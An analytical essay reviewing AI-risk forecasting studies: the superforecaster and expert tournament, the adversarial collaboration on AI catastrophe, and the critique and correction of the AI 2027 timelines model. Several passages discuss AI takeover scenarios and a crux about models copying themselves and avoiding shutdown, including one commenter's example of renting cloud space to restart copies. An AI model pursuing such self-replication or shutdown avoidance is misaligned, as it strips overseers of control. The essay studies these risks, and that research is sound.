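The first premise is true, but the four results are weaker evidence than they appear, because they probably all happened for the same reason, that AI improved faster than almost anyone expected. Counting them as a single surprise, and dividing the experts' average of 24.6% by the superforecasters' 9.7%, gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in the experts' favour. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios would give about 65 to 1.

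The climate questions cast some doubt on the second premise. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines for capturing carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The climate and AI experts were mostly different people, but the results fit the idea that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field. If so, the AI experts may have done better because AI happened to be the field where that expectation was right.

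The third premise matters most. Forecasting a benchmark score requires knowledge of computing power, training methods and the benchmark itself. Forecasting extinction also requires judging whether AI would have a reason to attack people, whether governments would regulate it in time, and whether armies would put it in charge of weapons. AI researchers have no special training in most of this, and superforecasters' record in geopolitics may be more relevant to some of it. Technical skill doesn't guarantee familiarity with the arguments about AI risk either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had limited exposure to the main concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least worried. This doesn't show that the worried experts are right, because people who already worry have more reason to study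 the subject.

Still, the two kinds of knowledge overlap. Some superforecasters thought the risk was low partly because they expected AI progress to stall, and that reason is weaker now. But when the institute asked them to assume AGI by 2070, their estimate of extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold to only 1%, a sixth of the experts' estimate under the same assumption. This suggests that being wrong about capabilities explains only a small part of the gap.

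The institute also checked directly whether more accurate forecasters held particular views on long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. This is weak evidence against trusting either side because of its short-range record. The accuracy scores covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so they could hide a link between accuracy on AI and views on AI risk. Even in a test limited to AI, it would be hard to separate skill from luck, because so few AI outcomes are known and all of them were surprising in the same direction.

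By contrast, participants in both groups who did better on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of experts, only five people, gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasting together. The scores may therefore measure familiarity with superforecasters' views more than the ability to predict what AI will do.

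Not all good forecasters share the tournament superforecasters' low estimates. Commenters on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* discuss how far these estimates fall below those of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. One commenter guesses that Samotsvety's members know more about the technology and have thought about the question for longer, but warns that the two groups answered different questions.

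Using the 2025 results to reweight the two groups' forecasts should raise an undecided reader's estimate of extinction risk only slightly. If she starts by giving equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, her estimate of extinction by 2100 is about 1.7%. If she fully accepts the second and third premises, a likelihood ratio of 2.5 raises the experts' weight to 71% and her estimate to about 2.3%. If she doubts either premise, her estimate should rise less. The experts also underestimated AI progress, so their 3% is not an upper limit, and this might be a better reason for her to go higher.

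The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts did. Either result will test the two groups' views on capabilities much more than their views on extinction.

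Some decisions don't depend on which group is right. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second, but only when they imagined a world that spent nothing on such risks and had $50 billion to allocate.

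## Skeptics and worried experts working together for eight weeks

Peter McCluskey had wanted the 2022 tournament to focus on a few cruxes. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its next study, which ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. The study used adversarial collaboration, a method the institute took from psychology.

### How psychologists work with their opponents

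In an adversarial collaboration, two scientists who disagree design a study together instead of publishing the usual critical comment and reply. They often have a neutral arbiter to settle arguments about the design. Daniel Kahneman wrote in 2003 that the method would bring research closer to "the ideal of science as a cumulative social product".

Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, used adversarial collaboration on a dispute about politics and stubbornness. They compared three hypotheses: that people on the right adjust their beliefs to evidence less than others do, that people at both extremes adjust less, and that left and right are alike. They preregistered two studies in the United States with 6,181 participants and found that, in the words of the paper's title, "The Answer Depends on the Question".

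Mixed results like this seem normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed the 87 people behind 18 adversarial collaborations and received 29 replies. About 34% of respondents reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, for example that each theory held under different conditions. One participant said that people rarely change their minds but do become a little more open-minded.

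No respondent said that the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough, given the evidence. Some of the five may have been right, but it is unlikely that everyone whose side lost skipped the survey, so self-serving memories probably explain part of the pattern. The survey also left out the worst experiences, because everyone who answered had finished or nearly finished a project. Of those 29 people, 27 would do it again, though nine of them only in the right circumstances, and none thought the work was worse than their usual research.

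### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives a full account of the AI study. Their journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The researchers chose the 11 skeptics from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had a reputation for good reasoning and for working well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field.

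The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested the first candidates, and the organisers then searched more widely.

The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when discussions turned combative. The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, partly because the skeptics had extra reading and question sessions with AI risk experts. The study was therefore a better test of whether hearing the other side's case would change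 the skeptics' minds than of whether it would change the worried participants' minds.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, average | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001%–3% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Worried participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried participants, average | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Worried participants, range | 4%–65% | 2.4%–55% |

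The skeptics' forecasts did not move in a clear direction. Five raised theirs and four lowered them, and the median rose slightly while the average fell. A sixth raised hers only to correct a typing error. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but few of them credited the discussions. Three were reassured by the political reaction to GPT-4, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one gave no reason. The sixth had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that leaves people alive, which is not much more optimistic.

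The comparison with psychology is unfair in one respect, so this result may not be as bad for the method as it looks. Psychologists who agree on a test can run it and see the result before the project ends. Participants in the AI study agreed on questions about 2030, none of which were resolved during the eight weeks. They had completed only the first half of an adversarial collaboration, so the study shows that discussion changed their views very little, but not how they would respond to the evidence they asked for.

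### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or had different views of the world that go beyond AI.

The study gives moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement, which was the explanation critics of the 2022 tournament had favoured. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. Worried participants knew that skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. Skeptics knew that worried participants thought nobody had solved alignment and that competition would make companies careless. Seven skeptics and six worried participants were satisfied with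 the other group, while one skeptic and three worried participants were dissatisfied.

However, someone can list an opponent's arguments without seeing why they persuade anyone. The organisers judged the match themselves, and they didn't ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them. Some participants complained in the final survey that the other side hadn't. A stricter test would have mixed real skeptics' essays with imitations by worried participants and asked other skeptics to pick out the imitations.

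### What the answer to a question is worth

To test whether different expectations about 2030 explained the gap, participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of the most promising into quick forecasting questions, which took participants about ten minutes each, and chose four for about an hour's work. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider catastrophe if the event happened. The organisers then calculated how likely each person should consider catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

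They then scored the questions in two ways. The first, value of information, measures how much a person should expect the answer to change her own estimate. In the institute's crux example, the worried participant starts at 25% and would fall to 6.2% if the event happened or rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The event would be very good news, but there is an 80% chance that it won't happen, in which case her estimate will rise by less than five points.

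Rosenberg and colleagues compare such a question with an oracle who could tell her whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which would move her to 0% or 100%. They use a logarithmic score, which gives small probabilities more weight than plain subtraction does. With natural logarithms, the score for a move from p to q is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A fall from 25% to 6.2% has a 20% probability and scores 0.123, while a rise to 29.7% has an 80% probability and scores 0.006. The weighted average is 0.029. The oracle's answer would score 0.562 on average, so the question is worth about 5% as much. That share rises to 20% if the shifts are measured in plain percentage points, because the question would move her 7.5 points on average and the oracle's answer would move her 37.5.

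A question has no value if neither answer would change the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the published data and code for the study, Eve thinks there is a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attack happens.

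By this measure, several popular topics of debate were nearly useless as cruxes. For the median person in either group, there was no value in learning whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government would require companies to test AI before release. The single best question due by 2030 had about 5% of the value of an oracle for the median worried participant and 10% for the median skeptic.

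### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer. The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a worried participant, while the runner-up was best for seven.

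The organisers illustrate the result with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, skeptic | Yael, worried | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

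A positive finding would move Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael's worry would rise a lot and Blake's hardly at all. A negative finding would bring them closer. The organisers combine the pair's two forecasts into a 22% chance of a positive finding. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. The reduction is 5.35% on the organisers' logarithmic measure.

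The reduction is small because Yael can't expect her own estimate to change on average. If she is right that a positive finding has a 31.5% chance, her two possible estimates average 22.9%, which is her starting estimate, and the expected gap stays the same. If Blake is right that the chance is 15%, her estimates average 21.1% and the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. All of the expected narrowing, measured in points, comes from their disagreement about how likely the finding is, although most of their dispute is about what it would mean.

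Rosenberg and colleagues also describe an imaginary pair who have a nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would raise their estimate to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would lower it to below 1% if it didn't. Alice thinks such growth has a 1% chance and Bob 44%. In 2030 they would agree almost completely, because they disagree only about whether the growth will happen. The researchers were in effect looking for pairs like Alice and Bob, and they found few.

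The skeptics' low initial estimates also limit how far they can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently believe she has more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because that alone would put her current estimate above 0.1%.

But the 5% figure is for one question, and several answers could have a larger effect together. A positive METR finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%. A second, equally strong and independent finding would raise it to about 9%. Real findings about dangerous AI would probably overlap, so the second would have less effect. The organisers didn't ask about combinations, so it's unclear how much of the gap a decade of evidence might close.

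### Where the cruxes stand in late 2026

The questions asked in 2023 have deadlines around 2030 or later, so it is too early for a "no" on any of them. The best shared crux could be settled before the end of 2030 only if METR or a similar group reached a positive conclusion. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. A "yes" would therefore favour the worried group's view of the near future by 25 to 1, while a "no" would favour the skeptics' view by only about 1.3 to 1.

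A dispute about wording could spoil the test. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong asked what would count as an AI avoiding shutdown. It might be enough for the AI to rent space from several cloud companies and start a new copy whenever someone shut one down. Or it might have to break into secure computing centres, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers and be far harder than the other requirements. Evaluators who accept the easier reading could answer "yes" years before those who insist on the harder one.

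Even a clear "yes", meaning that evaluators had found the dangerous abilities by 2030, might not have the effect the medians suggest. James, a skeptic, said the abilities might exist "only barely" and that finding them would lead people to improve their defences. Zoe, on the worried side, would be slightly reassured that evaluators had caught the problem by then. Xander would add ten points to his estimate because dangerous AI would be closer than he had thought.

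Much of the progress since 2023 bears on questions that participants considered unimportant. AI has become far better at programming and mathematics, but the study's questions about AI coding and solving new mathematical problems had no value for the median skeptic and less than half a percent of an oracle's value for the median worried participant. Both groups had already thought the coding milestone more likely than not. The skeptics had said in advance that such progress wouldn't change their minds about catastrophe.

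### The next thousand years

The groups agreed much more about whether AI would become powerful than about when it would become dangerous. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields. But when the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never".

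The skeptics gave several reasons for a delay of centuries. Some important tasks might still need people, as self-driving cars have shown. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and power over the physical world might depend on robots. Society might decide not to use the AI it had built. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, compared with 4% for the median worried participant.

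One participant suggested asking about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI making people so miserable that they rated their lives below four out of ten on average.

| Chance that AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Worried participants | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
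| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The rows are medians of separate answers, so they don't add up exactly.)

Rosenberg and colleagues see this as substantial evidence that the groups differ over timing. I agree, but the table changes both the period and the list of outcomes. The worried group's final estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. With the wider list of outcomes and the same deadline, the ratio falls to less than five, and with the longer period as well, it falls to 1.3. In percentage points, however, the wider list increases the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period reduces it, to 10. Either way, the groups agree about a distant future that nobody knows how to forecast. Their agreement has little bearing on what to do this decade, because a 35% chance of disaster before 2100 calls for more urgency than the same chance spread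 over a millennium.

Ryan Greenblatt, the AI researcher who defended *AI 2027* against Newman, objected to the definitions in a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. He thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and he found the focus on it confusing and possibly misleading. He also couldn't tell whether AI would count as displacing humans if people took the advice of AI systems that faithfully represented their interests, gradually turned themselves into artificial minds, or chose AI successors who shared their values.

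His second objection weakens the dates of 2045 and 2450, because a skeptic who pictures an AI conquest and a worried participant who pictures people relying on AI advisers could give very different years while expecting the same future. The first objection explains less. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which doesn't require killing the last survivors, the medians were still 32% and 1%. But neither definition includes a takeover that kills few people, so the study measured the wrong thing for anyone who considers that the most likely disaster.

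### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues' last explanation is that the groups differ about more than AI. They started from different assumptions about how the world usually changes and disagreed over how far to trust theory. Skeptics often distrusted long chains of reasoning without real examples, and one compared fears about AI to the panic over the Y2K computer bug. Many skeptics would take a demonstration of dangerous behaviour seriously, but a theoretical solution to the alignment problem would not change the median skeptic's estimate, while it would lower the median worried participant's from 25% to 2%.

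Both groups used the same form of argument. Skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Soares had the same dispute with Carlsmith about listing the conditions for catastrophe, and no fact about AI settles which list to start from. To bring a skeptic from 0.12% to 20%, evidence would have to be about 200 times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Few arguments are that strong, so people's final estimates depend heavily on their initial ones.

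Participants also disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, which was one of the questions they forecast. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, and eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely. There were skeptics and worried experts on both sides. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that people had kept powerful AI under control.

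The worried group found the growth question the most valuable of all. Among questions due by 2030, each group found most valuable the one about whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. The worried group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares and Christiano, would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question about researchers said the answer would not affect them at all. Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure why he should follow them later.

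This question was the study's strongest divergent crux, meaning its answer should push people further apart. Riley, a worried participant at 30%, thought there was an 80% chance that the researchers wouldn't change their minds. Riley would rise to 33.8% if they didn't and fall to 15% if they did. Claire, a skeptic at one in a billion, would stay there either way.

Trusting one's peers can be reasonable. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly reasoned that if careful people changed their minds, they must have learned something surprising. But that trust makes it hard to separate the worldview explanation from a social one. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, while the worried participants came largely through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement, so the groups differed in training and friends as well as outlook. The organisers also noticed that skeptics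 met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, and early readers guessed that the worried group might be more open to new experiences, but nobody measured either trait. Rosenberg and colleagues propose running the same exercise on an unrelated dispute, which would help show whether the same people divide in the same way.

Research on political beliefs gives some reason not to blame either side's character. Bowes and colleagues studied which political camp responds less to evidence and found that the answer depended on what they asked. Something similar may be true here, since skeptics said they would respond to demonstrations and worried participants said they would respond to theoretical progress. Each group could look stubborn if offered only the kind of evidence the other group wanted.

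Analyzing transcripts of public debates is a cheaper way to find out where people disagree, and it can cover many more people than the institute could pay for eight weeks. *Why They Disagree* finds that podcast guests differ mainly over causes and predictions. This fits the 2023 study, in which Blake and Yael would draw different conclusions from the same METR report. But researchers working from transcripts can't ask the speakers how they would react to a discovery in 2030, and the answers to such questions were the most informative part of the institute's study. Mellers and colleagues have tried using AI in an adversarial collaboration between psychologists who disagree about how much members of minorities stand out. The opponents are still present in that collaboration and can object if the AI gets their views wrong.

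## AI 2027 and the critics who checked its model

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 with a computer model of when AI would overtake human programmers. Critics could download the model's code, whereas participants in the 2023 study could only question each other about their reasoning. The project paid two critics $500 each for finding mistakes, and acting on their criticisms moved one version of the model's forecast by more than two years.

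### The scenario and the forecast behind it

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had in its time. In their story, a company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. They called the story their best guess, which is easy to misread as a median forecast. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later because the possible delays stretch over decades. The project added a note explaining this in November 2025.

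Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define a superhuman coder as an AI that a company could run with 5% of its computing power, at 30 copies for each of its human research engineers, with each copy doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. They use two methods to forecast when one will arrive.

The time-horizon-extension model starts from METR's measurements of AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In early 2025 the best public model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people 15 minutes. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half, while Lifland said it would need one of ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

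The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts with a guess about when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for skills that the benchmark doesn't test, such as handling huge codebases. Lifland trusted this model more. In both models, AI also speeds up AI research along the way.

| Median date for a superhuman coder, as of April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
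|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon-extension | August 2027 | 2027 | No forecast |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement, with factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Not all of the hundreds of people who reviewed *AI 2027* before publication read it closely. Gary Marcus received the whole website but said he had read "a little piece". The forecasters at FutureSearch made their own estimates for the second model. For example, they thought AI would need 18 months to learn to work without outside feedback, while Lifland estimated six and Jurkovic three. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explains why his FutureSearch team expected superhuman coding later than the other forecasters did. The early review therefore exposed a large difference in judgement, which the project published, but nobody caught the mistakes in the code.

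### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main objection was to the timelines model's "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland had given this kind of growth a 45% probability and Jurkovic 40%, before counting any help from AI in research. They had described the curve in words, so titotal worked out the equation.

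Suppose the first doubling takes a time T0, and each later one takes a fraction α less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

T0 + T0(1 − α) + T0(1 − α)² + … + T0(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ = T0 × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α.

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into a time of T0/α. With the model's central values of 4.5 months for T0 and 0.1 for α, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, and Peter Johnson mocked this with his sloth example.

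The horizon after t months is the starting horizon multiplied by (1 − t/45)^−6.58. Starting from 15 minutes, and leaving out any speedup from AI doing research, this gives the following horizons in working time:

| Months from the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 years |
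| 44 | 5.5 weeks | 9 million years |
| 45 | 6.4 weeks | Infinite |

A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds and still got a median of 2035. Starting with a horizon 60 billion times shorter delays reaching Lifland's ten-year horizon by only eight months on the curve alone.

The project later replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how hard it is to double depends on how capable the AI already is. Extending the curve backward this way gives an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon a first doubling time of 16 years, and it would take 163 years to reach an infinite horizon. This answers the sloth example well, but it gives no reason to think that α is 10%.

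The projection depends heavily on α. It reaches infinity in 90 months if α is 5% and in 30 months if α is 15%, yet the original simulations used exactly 10% every time. titotal thought leaving out this uncertainty was indefensible, but by then Lifland had added it in an update, which moved the median by only one month. Uncertainty in both directions makes very early and very late dates more likely without moving the median much, while a wrong central value would shift the whole distribution.

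### The case for the curve

The write-up's weakest argument for superexponential growth was that companies had started releasing models sooner after training them. GPT-4 was rumoured to have been released seven months after its training finished, and Grok 3 one month after. titotal pointed out that shorter delays make progress look faster than it is. On the rumoured figures, the two models finished training six months further apart than their release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

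Another argument was that METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, compared with seven months since 2019. But the speedup could have been temporary, or a single jump to a faster steady pace. The project later agreed that the recent data were weak evidence.

Lifland and Jurkovic also thought that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Someone who can plan a one-month project and correct mistakes along the way already has most of the skills needed for a two-month project. Neither side had measured this, but titotal doubted that it holds for AI, which learns from examples, because there are many more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

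The remaining argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up at some point. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic weren't sure that infinite horizons were possible. By the end of the year, Lifland was defending the idea and said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. titotal found infinite horizons unreasonable, since a person with an unimaginably long time could accomplish a lot.

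I think the argument may be right about the end of the curve, but it does little to show when the acceleration begins. Lifland guessed that the acceleration becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, while the model could start it at 15 minutes. If doublings kept taking 4.5 months until the horizon reached one working week, and only then began to shorten by 10% each, AI would reach the ten-year horizon after 60 months instead of 37. Lifland's May 2025 update allowed for such a delay, though titotal found the delayed curve even harder to justify.

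Past data can't settle the matter either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched about equally well. One became infinite by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months by then. He also drew six curves that someone could defend by choosing which points to trust:

| Assumption about progress | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
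|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s curve with Jurkovic's central values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast doubling of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Progress speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run doubling continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

He endorsed none of them. The project team liked this part of the critique and said it would have fitted well on their blog. The first two curves now look too fast, because mid-2026 passed without a superhuman coder. The scenario's date for one, March 2027, is still five months away.

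### What the code really did

The write-up of the benchmarks-and-gaps model described fitting an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best humans. titotal found that the simulation never used this curve and that Lifland and Jurkovic had entered their own dates instead. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those dates and that he favours adjusting calculations by judgement, but he agreed the write-up should have been clearer.

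titotal made a mistake here too, first writing that the write-up left out these dates when a table listed them. He corrected his post and apologised. His own fit to the scores implied that AI had nearly reached its limit on RE-Bench, at about half the score of METR's reference solutions. Lifland reasonably objected that no forecaster should believe this. titotal didn't believe it either, and was arguing that such a fit is nearly useless until progress has clearly slowed.

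He also found that a graph project members had shared as new AI systems came out did not come from the model. Its caption described doublings that got 15% easier, while the model used 10%, and Lifland confirmed that he had meant the graph only as a rough illustration. Months later the project found that the graph's code did not match its caption. The project argued that the mix-up had understated its case, because the graph showed higher horizons for 2025 than a typical run of the model, so new systems would have looked even more impressive against the real forecast.

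The most serious error was in the model's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland put this multiplier at about 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists, and the code filled in the values between. titotal ran this part of the model backward and got about 0.6 for 2022. If the multiplier compares research with and without AI tools, a value below 1 means the tools were slowing researchers down. titotal concluded that the authors had chosen a bad equation.

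The code didn't match what Lifland intended. He meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, that part would be √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, for a multiplier of 1.87. The code instead interpolated the whole multiplier and got √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Simulated algorithmic progress at that point was therefore 64% faster than he intended.

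### From $500 to twenty-seven months

Lifland replied on the day the critique appeared, speaking for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. He accepted that the graph was unrepresentative, that the argument about release dates should be removed, and that the RE-Bench part fitted badly with the rest of the model. For raising these points, titotal would receive $500. But Lifland did not think the criticisms would significantly change their overall median. He had not had time to examine the section on research speedups closely, though the model's results there seemed reasonable to him.

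That was the section that led to the most expensive correction. Lifland later edited his reply to say that the median might move significantly after all. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reported that fixing the speedup error alone would have moved the median by about nine months. The larger total includes Johnson's criticisms:

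| Version of Lifland's time-horizon-extension model | Median date for a superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| Original, April 2025 | August 2027 |
| After changes Johnson suggested or inspired, May 2025 | February 2029 |
| After the speedup fix as well, late 2025 | November 2029 |

With the same changes, the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, though the project says a few of its own improvements also had a small effect. The largest of Johnson's changes, which shifted the forecast by about 13 months, better accounted for the fact that each advance in software takes more research than the last. The original model's oversimplification of this was an omission, whereas the speedup error was a mistake, because the code did something its author had not intended.

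The 27 months apply to one model with one forecaster's settings. Lifland's overall estimate in April 2025 was already 2030, later than the date from either of his models, partly because he expected most of the factors the models left out to cause delays. In effect, he had allowed for errors like these before anyone found them, unlike readers who took the model's date at face value.

### Whether a flawed model beats none

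The project's main defence was that people have to make decisions that depend on AGI timelines, whether or not they put numbers on those timelines. Lifland gave the example of someone considering law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. A student who ignores AGI because it is speculative is in effect assuming it is far away, and one who avoids all long commitments is assuming it may be close. The project argued that using a model along with intuition is better than using intuition alone. It compared its work to military exercises about an invasion of Taiwan, which can't predict a war but can leave commanders better prepared.

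titotal had no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise. He objected to people presenting them as rigorous research and basing life decisions on them. Physicists usually want a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good fit to existing data, and he thought this one had neither. He declined to offer his own dates, because they would also be shaky and might only make people overconfident. Instead he recommended plans that would work across a very wide range of futures.

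In the discussion below his post, Ben West asked which less shoddy model he should use. Gregory Lewis answered that one could use many different models, including some in which progress stalls, and give *AI 2027*'s very little weight. Another commenter argued that a formal model can be worse than no model, citing an influential economics paper that governments used to justify austerity before other researchers found an error in its spreadsheet.

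Lifland mostly agreed that plans should work under extreme uncertainty, but he argued that nobody can tell which plans do without some idea of how likely different futures are. For example, law school is a safe choice if AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, but it might not be if there is a one in three chance of AGI within five years.

Other readers took positions in between. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was grateful for the critique's substance but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data and could have done without "bad" in the title. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique but defends using flawed models. Its author had already run the code with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero, because the curve looked suspicious.

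I think the project is right that an explicit model is better than a hunch, mainly because outsiders can correct it. If Lifland had published only "probably around 2027", nobody could have found a nine-month error in it. This is a reason to publish models, but readers still have to decide how much to trust them, and titotal had the better case on that question. The project gave wide ranges and wrote that forecasting superhuman AI was an impossible task, but it didn't add a disclaimer to the timelines forecast itself until December 2025.

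### Forecasts after the corrections

By November 2025 the forecasters had pushed back their median dates for strong AGI, a later milestone than the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and their co-author Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. They attributed the changes to events since publication and improvements to the model.

Those events were still hard to interpret. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, up from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. The project calculated a doubling time of about seven months between the two release dates, which matched the old trend. It got about four months when it counted from its own model's publication on 1 April, which matched the faster trend. But it used 3.2 months for the second interval, when 1 April to 7 August is 4.2 months. The second doubling time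 should have been about 5.3 months, roughly midway between the two trends.

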